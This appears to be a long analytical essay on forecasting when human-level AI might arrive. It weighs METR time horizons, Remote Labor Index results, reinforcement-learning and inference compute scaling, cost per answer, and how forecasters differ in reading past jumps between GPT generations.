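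METR agrees that its tasks are mostly about software, and says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do every job. In follow-up work, it found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons were very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

That spread matters because human-level AI must do nearly all intellectual work. If the horizon in some necessary field is a hundredth of the one for software and grows just as fast, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. It would reach any given task length two years later than software on the fast trend, and almost four years later on the slow one. Both delays fit inside the decade, but the wait could be much longer if progress in other fields doesn't follow the same trend. A time horizon also means very little where task length doesn't predict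 success. Nguyen and Fithian point out that in METR's own study of video understanding, the time people needed was a poor guide to whether models would succeed. They also cite Mertens and colleagues, who found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

Automatic scoring also overstates models' ability. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. Its November update included work that calls for judgement. Models designed no new AI evaluations that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so developers have improved models fastest on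 the kind of task that METR finds easiest to score.

The difference can be large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well agents do its researchers' real work. The agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). They did well at checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. If we treat 46% as roughly 50%, the 50% horizon for this work is around two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's figure.

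Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much wider than that. He estimates that, at 80% success, models' horizons on METR's tasks are 33 times as long as on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. For September's best models, his ratio for OpenAI is 133. He converted index scores into horizons for this instead of using METR's measurements, and the largest ratio looks doubtful. It relies on an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September, but METR's November figure was 27 hours at 50% success, and an 80% horizon should be several times shorter than a 50% one.

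The 33-fold gap is more plausible. At the current pace, performance on real research work would lag performance on METR's tasks by 18 months, if both improve equally fast. Naam says the gap is widening, because the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, METR's trend couldn't be used to predict a date for real work. But four months at one company is a short record, and what researchers ask of their agents may have changed as the agents got better. Real assignments also include some that nobody could complete.

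Naam's ratio of 133 implies an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's work. Compared with a 50% horizon of two to four hours, requiring 80% success shortens the horizon 10- to 20-fold, rather than the fivefold assumed in the earlier example. On these figures, strict reliability standards would delay human-level AI by more than the table suggests.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to testing a whole job. It gives AI agents real projects that clients paid freelancers to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges find the agent's work at least as good as the professional's. This avoids two of the complaints against METR, since people judge the finished product and the work isn't limited to software.

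In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each managed about 21%. The projects were chosen because people had paid for them, so it is hard to attribute an increase this large to clean grading. The increase is strong evidence against the view that benchmark progress hardly carries over to paid work.

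A rough extrapolation uses the odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), because a percentage can't exceed 100. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, or 27-fold, in about 13 months. If they kept multiplying at that rate, the score would reach 90% in about ten more months and 99% in about 19. Those dates deserve little confidence because they rest on only two data points. The projects that no agent has completed may also be difficult for reasons that more training of the same kind won't fix.

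Even a score of 90% would leave part of the distance to human-level AI unmeasured. A freelancer can work from a client's written brief, but much salaried work has no brief. An accountant or a hospital administrator has to notice that something needs doing, find out from colleagues what happened last year, and live with the consequences of a bad decision. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI also covers such jobs, including those that nobody outsources.

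## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on reasoning

Between June 2024 and February 2025, Anthropic released three versions of Claude Sonnet that were equally good at predicting text, each with a pretraining loss of 0.279. But on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Pretraining loss didn't reflect the improvement because, as Kaplan points out, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. His article compares several OpenAI models in the same way, and 机器之心 lists the figures. The last column gives Epoch AI's public scores as a check.

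| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.6 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet o3 beats it by 12 points on Anthropic's index and almost 10 on Epoch AI's. The margins of error on the two Epoch AI scores don't overlap. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower limit on what a model can do but no upper limit (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

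Large gains in capability can come with almost no fall in loss. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss of OpenAI's models fell by 0.08 and their score on Epoch AI's index rose by about seven points, though GPT-3.5's score is very uncertain. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by only 0.002, but the score rose by 18 points.

Because reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, a model that used to find the right proof once in 50 tries may learn to find it most of the time, without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. It also learns to reason at length before answering by trying an approach, checking it and starting again. An answer with 30 times as much reasoning takes roughly 30 times as much computation to produce.

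The table therefore mixes the effects of reinforcement learning and of reasoning at inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more reinforcement learning than its predecessors, but Epoch AI also let it write up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Pretraining still matters too, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o without being a reasoning model. A forecaster now has to project compute for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference separately, and judge how much each improves performance.

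### The acceleration of 2024

Progress sped up at about the time these methods spread. Epoch AI found that its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by fitting eight curves to each of four measures. One was a straight line, one was a line that could bend once, and one was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The other five could grow steadily steeper, and the most extreme was a hyperbola. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added another data point and repeated. This is a better test than checking which curve fits all the data, because a flexible curve can fit the past closely and still predict badly.

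The pair of lines did best overall on the capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. On these three measures, reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for much. But WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

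Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines. This is a serious problem for forecasts to 2036, because the curves are very far apart by then. Epoch AI also warns that its three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to reinforcement learning.

The dates don't quite match either. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index. This is weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems, because a trend line that can bend only once must bend before a sudden jump to reach it.

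### The argument for a single gain

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, a similar acceleration may not be possible again. Developers began by using very little compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount enormously without raising their total costs much. Once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, any further increase would have to come from larger budgets.

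Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) compares the gains from reinforcement learning and inference compute, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from about 20% to 80% with 100 times as much inference compute, but only from about 33% to 66% with 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Scaling reinforcement learning therefore raised the score about half as much as scaling inference by the same factor, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

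Ord then compared both with pretraining. Each numbered GPT generation up to GPT-4 had used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before, and earlier studies suggested that a model needs roughly 1,000 times as much inference compute to gain as much. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, so it would have to grow a million-fold. Together, his estimates imply that

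generations gained = log₁₀(P) ÷ 2 + log₁₀(I) ÷ 3 + log₁₀(R) ÷ 6

P, I and R are the factors by which compute for pretraining, inference and reinforcement learning increases. If a developer increased all three kinds of compute tenfold, the new model would be one GPT generation better, and reinforcement learning would account for a sixth of the gain.

The next table shows why such a poor exchange rate didn't matter at first. It assumes that pretraining compute stays fixed and that total training compute grows fivefold a year.

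| Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Increase in total training compute | Time needed at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× | Under a month |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 4 months |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | 13 months |
| From 1,000% to 10,000% | 9.2× | 17 months |

Ord estimated that developers had already increased the compute used for reinforcement learning about a million-fold while at most doubling their total training compute. A chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company was using as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord thought the other leading companies were not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would be the last cheap one. He calculated that to repeat the whole million-fold increase, xAI would have to replace each of the 200,000 chips that trained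 Grok 4 with five data centres as large as the one that held them all, and use five years of the world's electricity.

Assuming the first million-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute took two years, it added half a GPT generation a year. If that compute then grew fivefold a year, it would add 0.12 of a generation a year.

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, made a similar prediction without relying on Ord's exchange rate. It noted that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, and predicted a return to the old pace of seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute. Even then, two years of faster doubling would have made horizons about 10 times as long as they would have been at the old pace, a gain equal to two extra years of progress at that pace. The post still said the current rate suggested a median of three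 years to AGI. Developers had found one way to improve their models faster without increasing compute faster, so they might find another.

Bouchard (2025), in *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, drew a far more pessimistic conclusion, using Ord's calculation as one of several reasons to put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 well below one in 1,000. But Ord calculated the cost of only one input, assuming methods stay as they were in 2025, and a probability that low would require every other route to fail too. Bouchard also argued that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, but this claim became outdated when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems.

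### How reliable is the exchange rate?

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) criticises Ord's estimate for depending heavily on a few points in charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures. It adds that better training methods can change how steeply scores rise with compute. In one study, at a much smaller scale than o1, the slope under one method of reinforcement learning was more than twice the slope under another. If developers doubled the slope Ord measured, a gain worth one GPT generation would need 1,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million times. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was only a small part of the total cost.

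Ord's explanation for the shallow slope also has a gap. He points out that reinforcement learning gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does, since a long attempt may yield only a pass or a fail. A reader of *How well does RL scale?*, the version of his essay on LessWrong, objected that a constant disadvantage of this size would shift the whole line to the right on a logarithmic chart without flattening it. For the slope to fall, the disadvantage has to grow as training continues, which may well happen but doesn't follow from the information argument alone.

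Another reader made the more basic objection that reinforcement learning and inference aren't substitutes. Extra reasoning helps a model only up to some ceiling, and reinforcement learning raises that ceiling. Nobody expects a version of Grok 4 that was only pretrained to match the finished one just by thinking for 100 times as long. Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning useful, and said most of its benefit came from this. The formula above adds the two contributions as if they were independent, so it probably understates what developers gain by increasing both.

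### What happened in 2026

The predicted slowdown hasn't appeared in the totals. Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months, though on a new set of tasks. Anthropic's figures show no slowdown either.

| Claude models compared | Months apart | Fall in loss | Rise in Anthropic's index | Index points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) to 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 8 | 0 | 10.5 | 16 |
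| 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 (June 2026) | 16 | 0.029 | 29.4 | 22 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 (August 2026) | 2 | 0.002 | 4.7 | 28 |
| Unreleased internal models, August to November 2026 | 3 | 0.013 | 10.5 | 42 |

Sonnet and Fable are different lines of models, and an index point at 175 may not represent the same improvement as one at 135. The yearly rates in the last two rows are rough because they cover only two or three months. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index probably gives more weight to programming and agents than Epoch AI's does. Still, a return to the pace of 2023 should have shown up by now.

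But the table also shows why 2026 was a poor test of the single-gain argument. Pretraining began to improve again just when reinforcement learning was supposed to run out of cheap compute. Don't Worry About the Vase attributes almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 to reasoning and the training that follows pretraining. In 2026, the company's pretraining loss fell several times faster than before. If reinforcement learning did start to contribute less, better pretraining could have hidden the decline. This would also explain why the capabilities index didn't speed up to match the faster fall in loss. Other explanations are possible, because nobody knows how many index points a given fall in loss is worth.

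Ord wrongly assumed that pretraining had stalled, and wrote that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. If pretraining had stalled, a slowdown in reinforcement learning would have slowed progress as a whole.

His estimate of how much extra reinforcement learning compute improves a model has held up better than his forecast. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for all their training, so reinforcement learning compute can't have grown by anything close to another factor of a million. By his estimate, even a hundredfold increase would have produced only a third of the improvement between GPT generations. The rest of the progress must have come from pretraining, longer reasoning or better methods. Kaplan's article suggests that better methods mattered, since Anthropic now trains its models in thousands of different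 reinforcement learning environments, each a set of tasks with its own way of scoring success.

Some evidence of a slowdown appeared early in the year. A reader of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that horizons at an 80% success rate had returned to their earlier growth rate after o3, while those at 50% kept accelerating. According to Todd, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 14 hours at 50% but only one hour at 80%. Some readers suspected noise in the 50% figures. If the 80% figures are the better guide, progress in reliable work may have slowed well before the headline 50% trend showed it.

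### The price of each answer

A developer pays for training once but pays for inference every time someone uses the model:

cost per answer = training cost ÷ number of answers + inference cost per answer

Suppose a training run costs $225 million, the model gives 10 billion answers, and each answer takes one cent of computation. The total cost per answer is 3.25 cents. Doubling the training budget raises it to 5.5 cents, while having the model reason 30 times as long instead raises it to about 32 cents. With 10 times as many customers, the larger training budget would add only a fifth of a cent per answer, but the longer reasoning would still add 29 cents.

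Ord doubts that customers would pay for much longer reasoning. Many people spend about $1 a day on AI, and he puts the limit for most consumers at around $10 in the near future. A gain worth one GPT generation, achieved entirely through longer reasoning, would cost them $1,000 a day. One reader replied that models which can finish longer tasks are worth more to the buyer. For human-level AI, it is better to compare the cost with the value of the work, because an employer would weigh it against a salary.

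The cost of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it falls five- to tenfold a year, after allowing for changes in the amount of reasoning that models need. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 43 million tokens to answer about 27% of the problems on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark. In December, GPT-5.2 needed five million tokens to do the same, at about a third of the cost.

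These falling costs matter for any definition of human-level AI that includes a price. In Epoch AI's example, the first AI able to rebuild a complicated piece of software charges $50,000 for the job. Suppose a person would do it for $5,000. The AI then meets Legg's minimal standard for this job immediately, because that standard ignores cost. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition allows five times the human cost, or $25,000, which the AI would reach in about five months if costs fell fivefold a year. The researcher survey's definition requires AI to be cheaper than people, which would take 17 months at the same rate. If the first version cost 1,000 times as much as a person, the wait would be more than three years under the panel's definition and more than four under the survey's. A forecaster who expects the ability itself around 2034 could therefore give quite different probabilities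 for 2036 under the three definitions.

So far, cost has not been the obstacle in software. The LessWrong essay *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …* found that, on tasks at the limit of their ability, the newest models cost no more relative to a person than earlier ones did. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, a cap 160 times stricter than the panel's. On this evidence, longer reasoning has not made AI progress less affordable, although Ord had argued that there was moderate evidence of rising hourly costs.

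The comparison is harder for open-ended research, where much of the human cost goes into ideas that fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to make it using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that each 1% improvement took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work. AI agents had made only small contributions.

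Rising demand could also stop prices from falling. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that an H100 chip rented for about $2 an hour and could run about ten AI workers at GPT-5's level. Rents had been falling by around 30% a year, but had just risen by 30% in four months. He thought companies might bid the rent up towards $50 an hour if AI could replace office workers. That would cancel two years of fivefold annual cost reductions, although with ten workers per chip, each AI worker would still cost only $5 an hour.

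## Why the same increase in compute is read as different jumps in ability

Forecasters who agree about compute, methods and test scores can still disagree about how much ability the next increase in compute will bring. Many judge this by the step from OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, to GPT-4, released in 2023. GPT-4 took almost two orders of magnitude more training compute and was far more capable. Someone who thinks human-level AI is two more steps of that size away might expect it around 2030. Someone who thinks it is five steps away may doubt that it will arrive within the ten years to the end of 2036.

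### What each GPT generation added

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who used to work at OpenAI, likened GPT-2 to a preschooler because it could write a few plausible sentences but could barely count to five. He likened GPT-3 to a primary-school pupil who could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic. GPT-4 did better than the vast majority of high-school students on their exams. The compute figures for these three models come from Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord.

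| Models compared | Increase in training compute | Orders of magnitude | How people described the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-3 (2020) | 75× | 1.9 | Preschooler to primary-school pupil |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 (2023) | 67× | 1.8 | Primary-school pupil to able high-school student |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 (2025) | 3× or 10× | 0.5 or 1 | On trend, or a disappointment |

Training compute is only part of what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI's methods also improved over nearly three years. If better methods raised effective compute 2.8-fold a year, as *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated, they added about 1.3 orders of magnitude, and effective compute rose by about three orders instead of the two from training compute alone. OpenAI had also begun to train its models on people's ratings of their answers. Anyone who divides the improvement from the original GPT-3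 to GPT-4 by the increase in training compute therefore credits that compute with gains that also came from better methods and training on ratings.

Even the amount of compute used to train GPT-4.5 is uncertain. Epoch AI puts it at 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, about three times GPT-4's, and labels the estimate low-precision. But Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes an OpenAI system architect who said the company was "aiming for another 10x jump". GPT-4.5 scored 8.9 points more than GPT-4o on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is 39 points per order of magnitude of compute using Epoch AI's estimates for both models, but only 12 if GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. In either case, better methods explain some of the gain.

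tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, assumed the tenfold figure and checked whether GPT-4.5 was as good as it should have been. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models within eight months, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Their training methods probably differed little, so their scores show roughly what extra compute buys. GPT-4.5 was on or above the line that these models imply. If the increase was only threefold, it beat the line by more.

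Many people still saw GPT-4.5 as a failure, since a model can be on trend per unit of compute and still be poor value for money. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, and regarded this as a disaster. According to Lockwood, OpenAI also charged 15 times as much for the text customers sent to GPT-4.5 as for text sent to GPT-4o, and 10 times as much for the text it wrote.

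GPT-5 then broke the pattern of hundredfold increases. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains how OpenAI could improve on GPT-4.5 with less compute. Before reasoning models, a developer might have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on the training that follows. With the new techniques, the developer could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. Epoch AI offers the tenfold saving as a rough illustration, based on limited data.

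In raw compute, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are less than one order of magnitude apart, or about half a step. But GPT-5 was 1.05 above GPT-4 on the ability scale of Ho and colleagues. To gain that much from compute alone, a developer would have needed e^(1.05 ÷ 0.168), or about 500, times as much. That is 2.7 orders of magnitude, or nearly one and a half steps. If Ho and colleagues had used Llama 2 alone to estimate how much ability rises with compute, the distance would be 2.1 orders, or about one step. With Llama 3.1 alone, it would be 4.6 orders, or more than two steps.

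### Two steps or five

In 2023, the forecaster Matthew Barnett and a reader had this kind of disagreement over a curve Barnett had published for the compute needed to train AI that transforms the economy. The reader put the curve's peak at about 10³⁵ operations, ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4, and counted that as five steps like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two steps, or four orders of magnitude, seemed more reasonable to the reader, since that is roughly the distance from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

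Suppose two analysts apply these distances to today's best models, counting from the end of 2026, and agree that effective compute will grow tenfold a year. The first expects human-level AI at the end of 2030 and the second at the end of 2036. If growth falls to threefold a year after 2030, the first date doesn't change. But the second analyst's forecast still requires six of its ten orders of magnitude, which would take 12.6 years at 0.48 orders a year, so her date moves to the middle of 2043. The more growth in compute a forecaster thinks necessary, the more her forecast depends on how long investment keeps growing.

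But Barnett and his reader disagreed less than it seemed. Barnett replied that his curve was an upper bound, and that his own estimate centred on 10³² operations using 2023 methods. He also measured the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 in effective compute, which made it about three orders of magnitude instead of two. Seven orders of magnitude are then 2.3 steps, close to the reader's two. The table shows how much the dates change with the definition of a step.

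| Size of a step | Growth in effective compute | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders | Tenfold a year | End of 2030 | End of 2036 |
| 2 orders | Tenfold until the end of 2030, then threefold | End of 2030 | Mid-2043 |
| 3 orders | Tenfold a year | End of 2032 | End of 2041 |
| 3 orders | Tenfold until the end of 2030, then threefold | Early 2035 | Early 2054 |

Two people who both say "two more GPT steps" can therefore differ by two to four years without disagreeing about AI. Someone who says two steps and someone who says five do disagree about AI, because they interpret the effects of past increases in compute differently.

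### Steady steps and diminishing returns

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), the opening chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner predicted another jump in ability as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the jump from preschooler to high-school student. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between those two models. He expected it to grow another 100,000-fold in the four years to the end of 2027, although the yearly rates he gave, half an order of magnitude from compute and half from methods, come to only 10,000-fold. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", the removal of obvious handicaps, for example by giving a chatbot tools and letting it work as an agent. He concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

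His best evidence is the record of people who expected the trend to stop. In 2021, researchers released MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, and argued that larger models alone would be an impractical way to solve them. GPT-3 solved about 5% of the problems. A year later, the best model solved 50%, far above the top of the range that professional forecasters had given. By 2024, the best models solved more than 90%.

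The comparison with children is the weak point, because school years follow a fixed order and a child who reaches high school has improved at nearly everything. An order of magnitude more compute is not guaranteed to take a model from the level of a high-school student to that of a researcher. Models also improve unevenly. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3 on exams, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2023) pointed out in *Will scaling work?* that it could complete only 1.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test that uses real changes to software projects.

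Ord looks at the same three GPT models and thinks the returns are poor. He points out that in most areas of life, people would expect to see an improvement if they put in 70 times the resources, and if they constantly needed such increases, they would think things were going badly. He supports this with the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, in which loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05. Halving the loss therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

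That figure sounds much worse than the hundredfold increase in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, mostly because it is for halving the total loss, while theirs is for halving only the reducible loss. For a large modern model, most of the total loss in their formula is the floor, so no amount of compute could halve the total. Ord also notes that their curve bends away from a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which he takes as a sign of even worse scaling. But a floor would cause this bend even if the loss above it kept falling at a steady rate.

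His broader point doesn't depend on the choice of loss. Suppose ability rises by a fixed amount, k, with each tenfold increase in compute:

ability = k × log₁₀(C)

Going from 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations takes 9 × 10²⁶ extra operations. The next gain in ability of the same size takes another 9 × 10²⁷. Aschenbrenner would call these two equal steps forward, Ord would say the second takes ten times as much extra compute, and both would be right. They can use the same curve and predict the same ability from any given amount of compute. Ord himself says that progress is impressive as a function of time, even if it isn't as a function of resources.

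They differ on whether the resources will keep growing. At the price used earlier, $225 million for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, a run would cost $2.25 trillion after two more hundredfold increases in raw compute. Better chips and methods would reduce that, but Ord thinks better methods only lower the cost of each level of ability by a constant factor, without changing the shape of the curve. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this for recent versions of the Transformer but not for its invention, because the Transformer's advantage over older networks grew with scale.

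Gwern, in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, argues that "diminishing returns" should mean results worse than the known scaling laws predict. By that standard, GPT-4.5 showed no diminishing returns. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites an extrapolation which suggested that a billion-dollar version of one model would pass only about 80% of a test, and a trillion-dollar version 90%. People had already beaten both figures by using existing models more inventively.

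Ord accepts that the value of AI might also grow much faster than its scores. OpenAI has published charts in which its computing power and revenue both tripled each year. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord doubts that the extra compute caused the extra revenue. If it did, revenue would have to stay in direct proportion to compute even as OpenAI changed from scaling pretraining to scaling reinforcement learning and reasoning. He thinks it more likely that higher revenue lets OpenAI afford more compute. If so, the charts are little help in predicting what the next tenfold increase in compute will bring.

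### Thresholds

A smooth curve for average ability can hide sudden changes on particular tasks. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins it. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finishes the job 1% of the time. At 90% per step it finishes 12% of the time, at 95% it finishes 36%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. An employer would see a useless system become a useful one, although its accuracy per step had improved steadily.

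Reinforcement learning adds another threshold because it can reward only successes that occur. The believer in scaling makes this point in Patel's essay, an invented debate between a believer and a sceptic. If a model solves a type of problem once in 100 tries, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one success to learn from. If it succeeds once in 100,000 tries, the chance is 0.1%. A modest improvement in pretraining could therefore make a class of problems learnable, and reinforcement learning might then raise the success rate from 1% to 90%.

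On this reading, the forecaster should ask which abilities lie just beyond the current models, since she can learn little from the size of the last step. CSET allows that small improvements might "unlock" valuable or risky capabilities, which could justify policymakers intervening to encourage or prevent them. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, applies the idea to reasoning. If an answer that costs $100,000 to compute can settle an open research problem that a $100 answer can't, it hardly matters that raising test scores takes so much compute. The post's writer doesn't know whether such cases are common. Pachocki's idea that each range of loss brings its own new abilities is similar.

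Nobody can locate a threshold before a model crosses it. The next important one might be half an order of magnitude of compute away, or six, so forecasters who believe in thresholds should widen their forecasts in both directions. Some apparent thresholds result from how a test is scored. If the test gave credit for each of the 20 steps, the score of the model above would rise gradually from 80% to 99%.

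Sudden improvements on single tasks may also average out. Human-level AI has to do nearly all intellectual work, which includes thousands of tasks with thresholds at different points. The share of work that AI can do might therefore rise quite smoothly, even if its ability at each task jumps. AI research is the most important possible exception, because AI that could do it might reach the other thresholds sooner. Forecasters disagree about how strong this effect would be.

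### Abilities that compute may not supply

The most common view among AI researchers, at least until recently, was that more compute for current methods would not be enough to reach AGI. AAAI, a scientific society for AI research, surveyed 475 people for its March 2025 report on the future of the field. Of these, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in companies. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI.

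The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises what the society's panel of 24 experienced researchers thought was missing: current systems struggle with long-term planning, can't learn continuously and have no structured memory of particular events. An employee whose manager corrects a mistake in March usually remembers it in June, but a language model normally starts each new conversation with the same parameters, so it can use the correction only if someone wrote it down and gives it the note.

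Patel's sceptic sees a deeper problem, which is that models learn much less from each example than people do. A child who hears that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but a model trained on no astronomy couldn't absorb the idea from a single copy of Copernicus, because each training example changes it only very slightly. Models have needed the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input to reach what the sceptic considers mediocre reasoning. If training is this inefficient, scaling it up might never produce a system that learns a new job as a person does.

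The believer replies that evolution seems to have produced human intelligence largely by scaling. The human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size, which suggests that overcoming a chimpanzee's limitations didn't require a new design. Claims about what language models would never do have also been wrong before. Aschenbrenner cites Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who said in 2022 that even a "GPT-5000" would not be able to reason about simple physical interactions. GPT-4 could do so a year later. This record is a good reason to doubt such claims, but it doesn't show that scaling will also produce continual learning.

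The survey result is easy to misuse in a forecast because the question was about scaling current approaches and gave no date. Someone could answer "very unlikely" and still expect AGI by 2032 through a new method. Suppose a forecaster gives current methods a 25% chance of reaching human-level AI by the end of 2036 and, if they fail, gives a new method a 40% chance of reaching it by then. Her overall probability is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.40, or 55%. It is also unclear what counted as a current approach. Reasoning models were only a few months old when the survey appeared, and some respondents may have considered them a new method while others did not.

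On this view, the date of human-level AI would depend mainly on when researchers find something new, which we can't predict by extrapolating a trend. The number of GPT steps is therefore the wrong quantity to estimate, although extra compute would still help indirectly by letting researchers run more experiments.

### A conversation between three forecasters

In *AI Timelines* (2023), Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues spent three hours trying to find out why their forecasts differed so much. They were forecasting when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs of 2023. Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of four years. Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil, then at Epoch AI, gave 40.

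Kokotajlo and Cotra both used compute-based models and agreed that the useful question was how many more GPT-sized jumps AI needed. Kokotajlo said GPT-4 was already good at coding, and he couldn't believe it was ten years and four orders of magnitude of compute away from a system that worked like a remote OpenAI engineer at ten times the speed. Cotra answered that the same four orders of magnitude were less than two GPT generations, which seemed about right to her. She had repeatedly expected impressive lab results to become valuable products sooner than they did.

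This reflected a disagreement about how much models learn on the job. Cotra observed that human brains evolved for hunting antelope on the savannah but now run companies. Language models had nothing like that ability to transfer what they had learned. She expected AI to do AI research without it, using abilities trained for that one purpose, much as a grizzly bear catches salmon by instinct. But she thought the gaps would cause many small failures, which would take larger models or more engineering to fix. Kokotajlo accepted the description but thought the fixes would be quick.

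Erdil gave more weight to the possibility that the whole framework was wrong. He put a 50% chance on someday concluding that a compute-based model had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of this, he would have more or less agreed with Cotra. Otherwise he saw no clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait. Cotra's median was 13 years, or 2036, so this reasoning implies at least a 25% chance of AGI by then, half of her 50%. Erdil's own median was 40 years, and he put a one-in-three chance on AGI taking more than 75 years.

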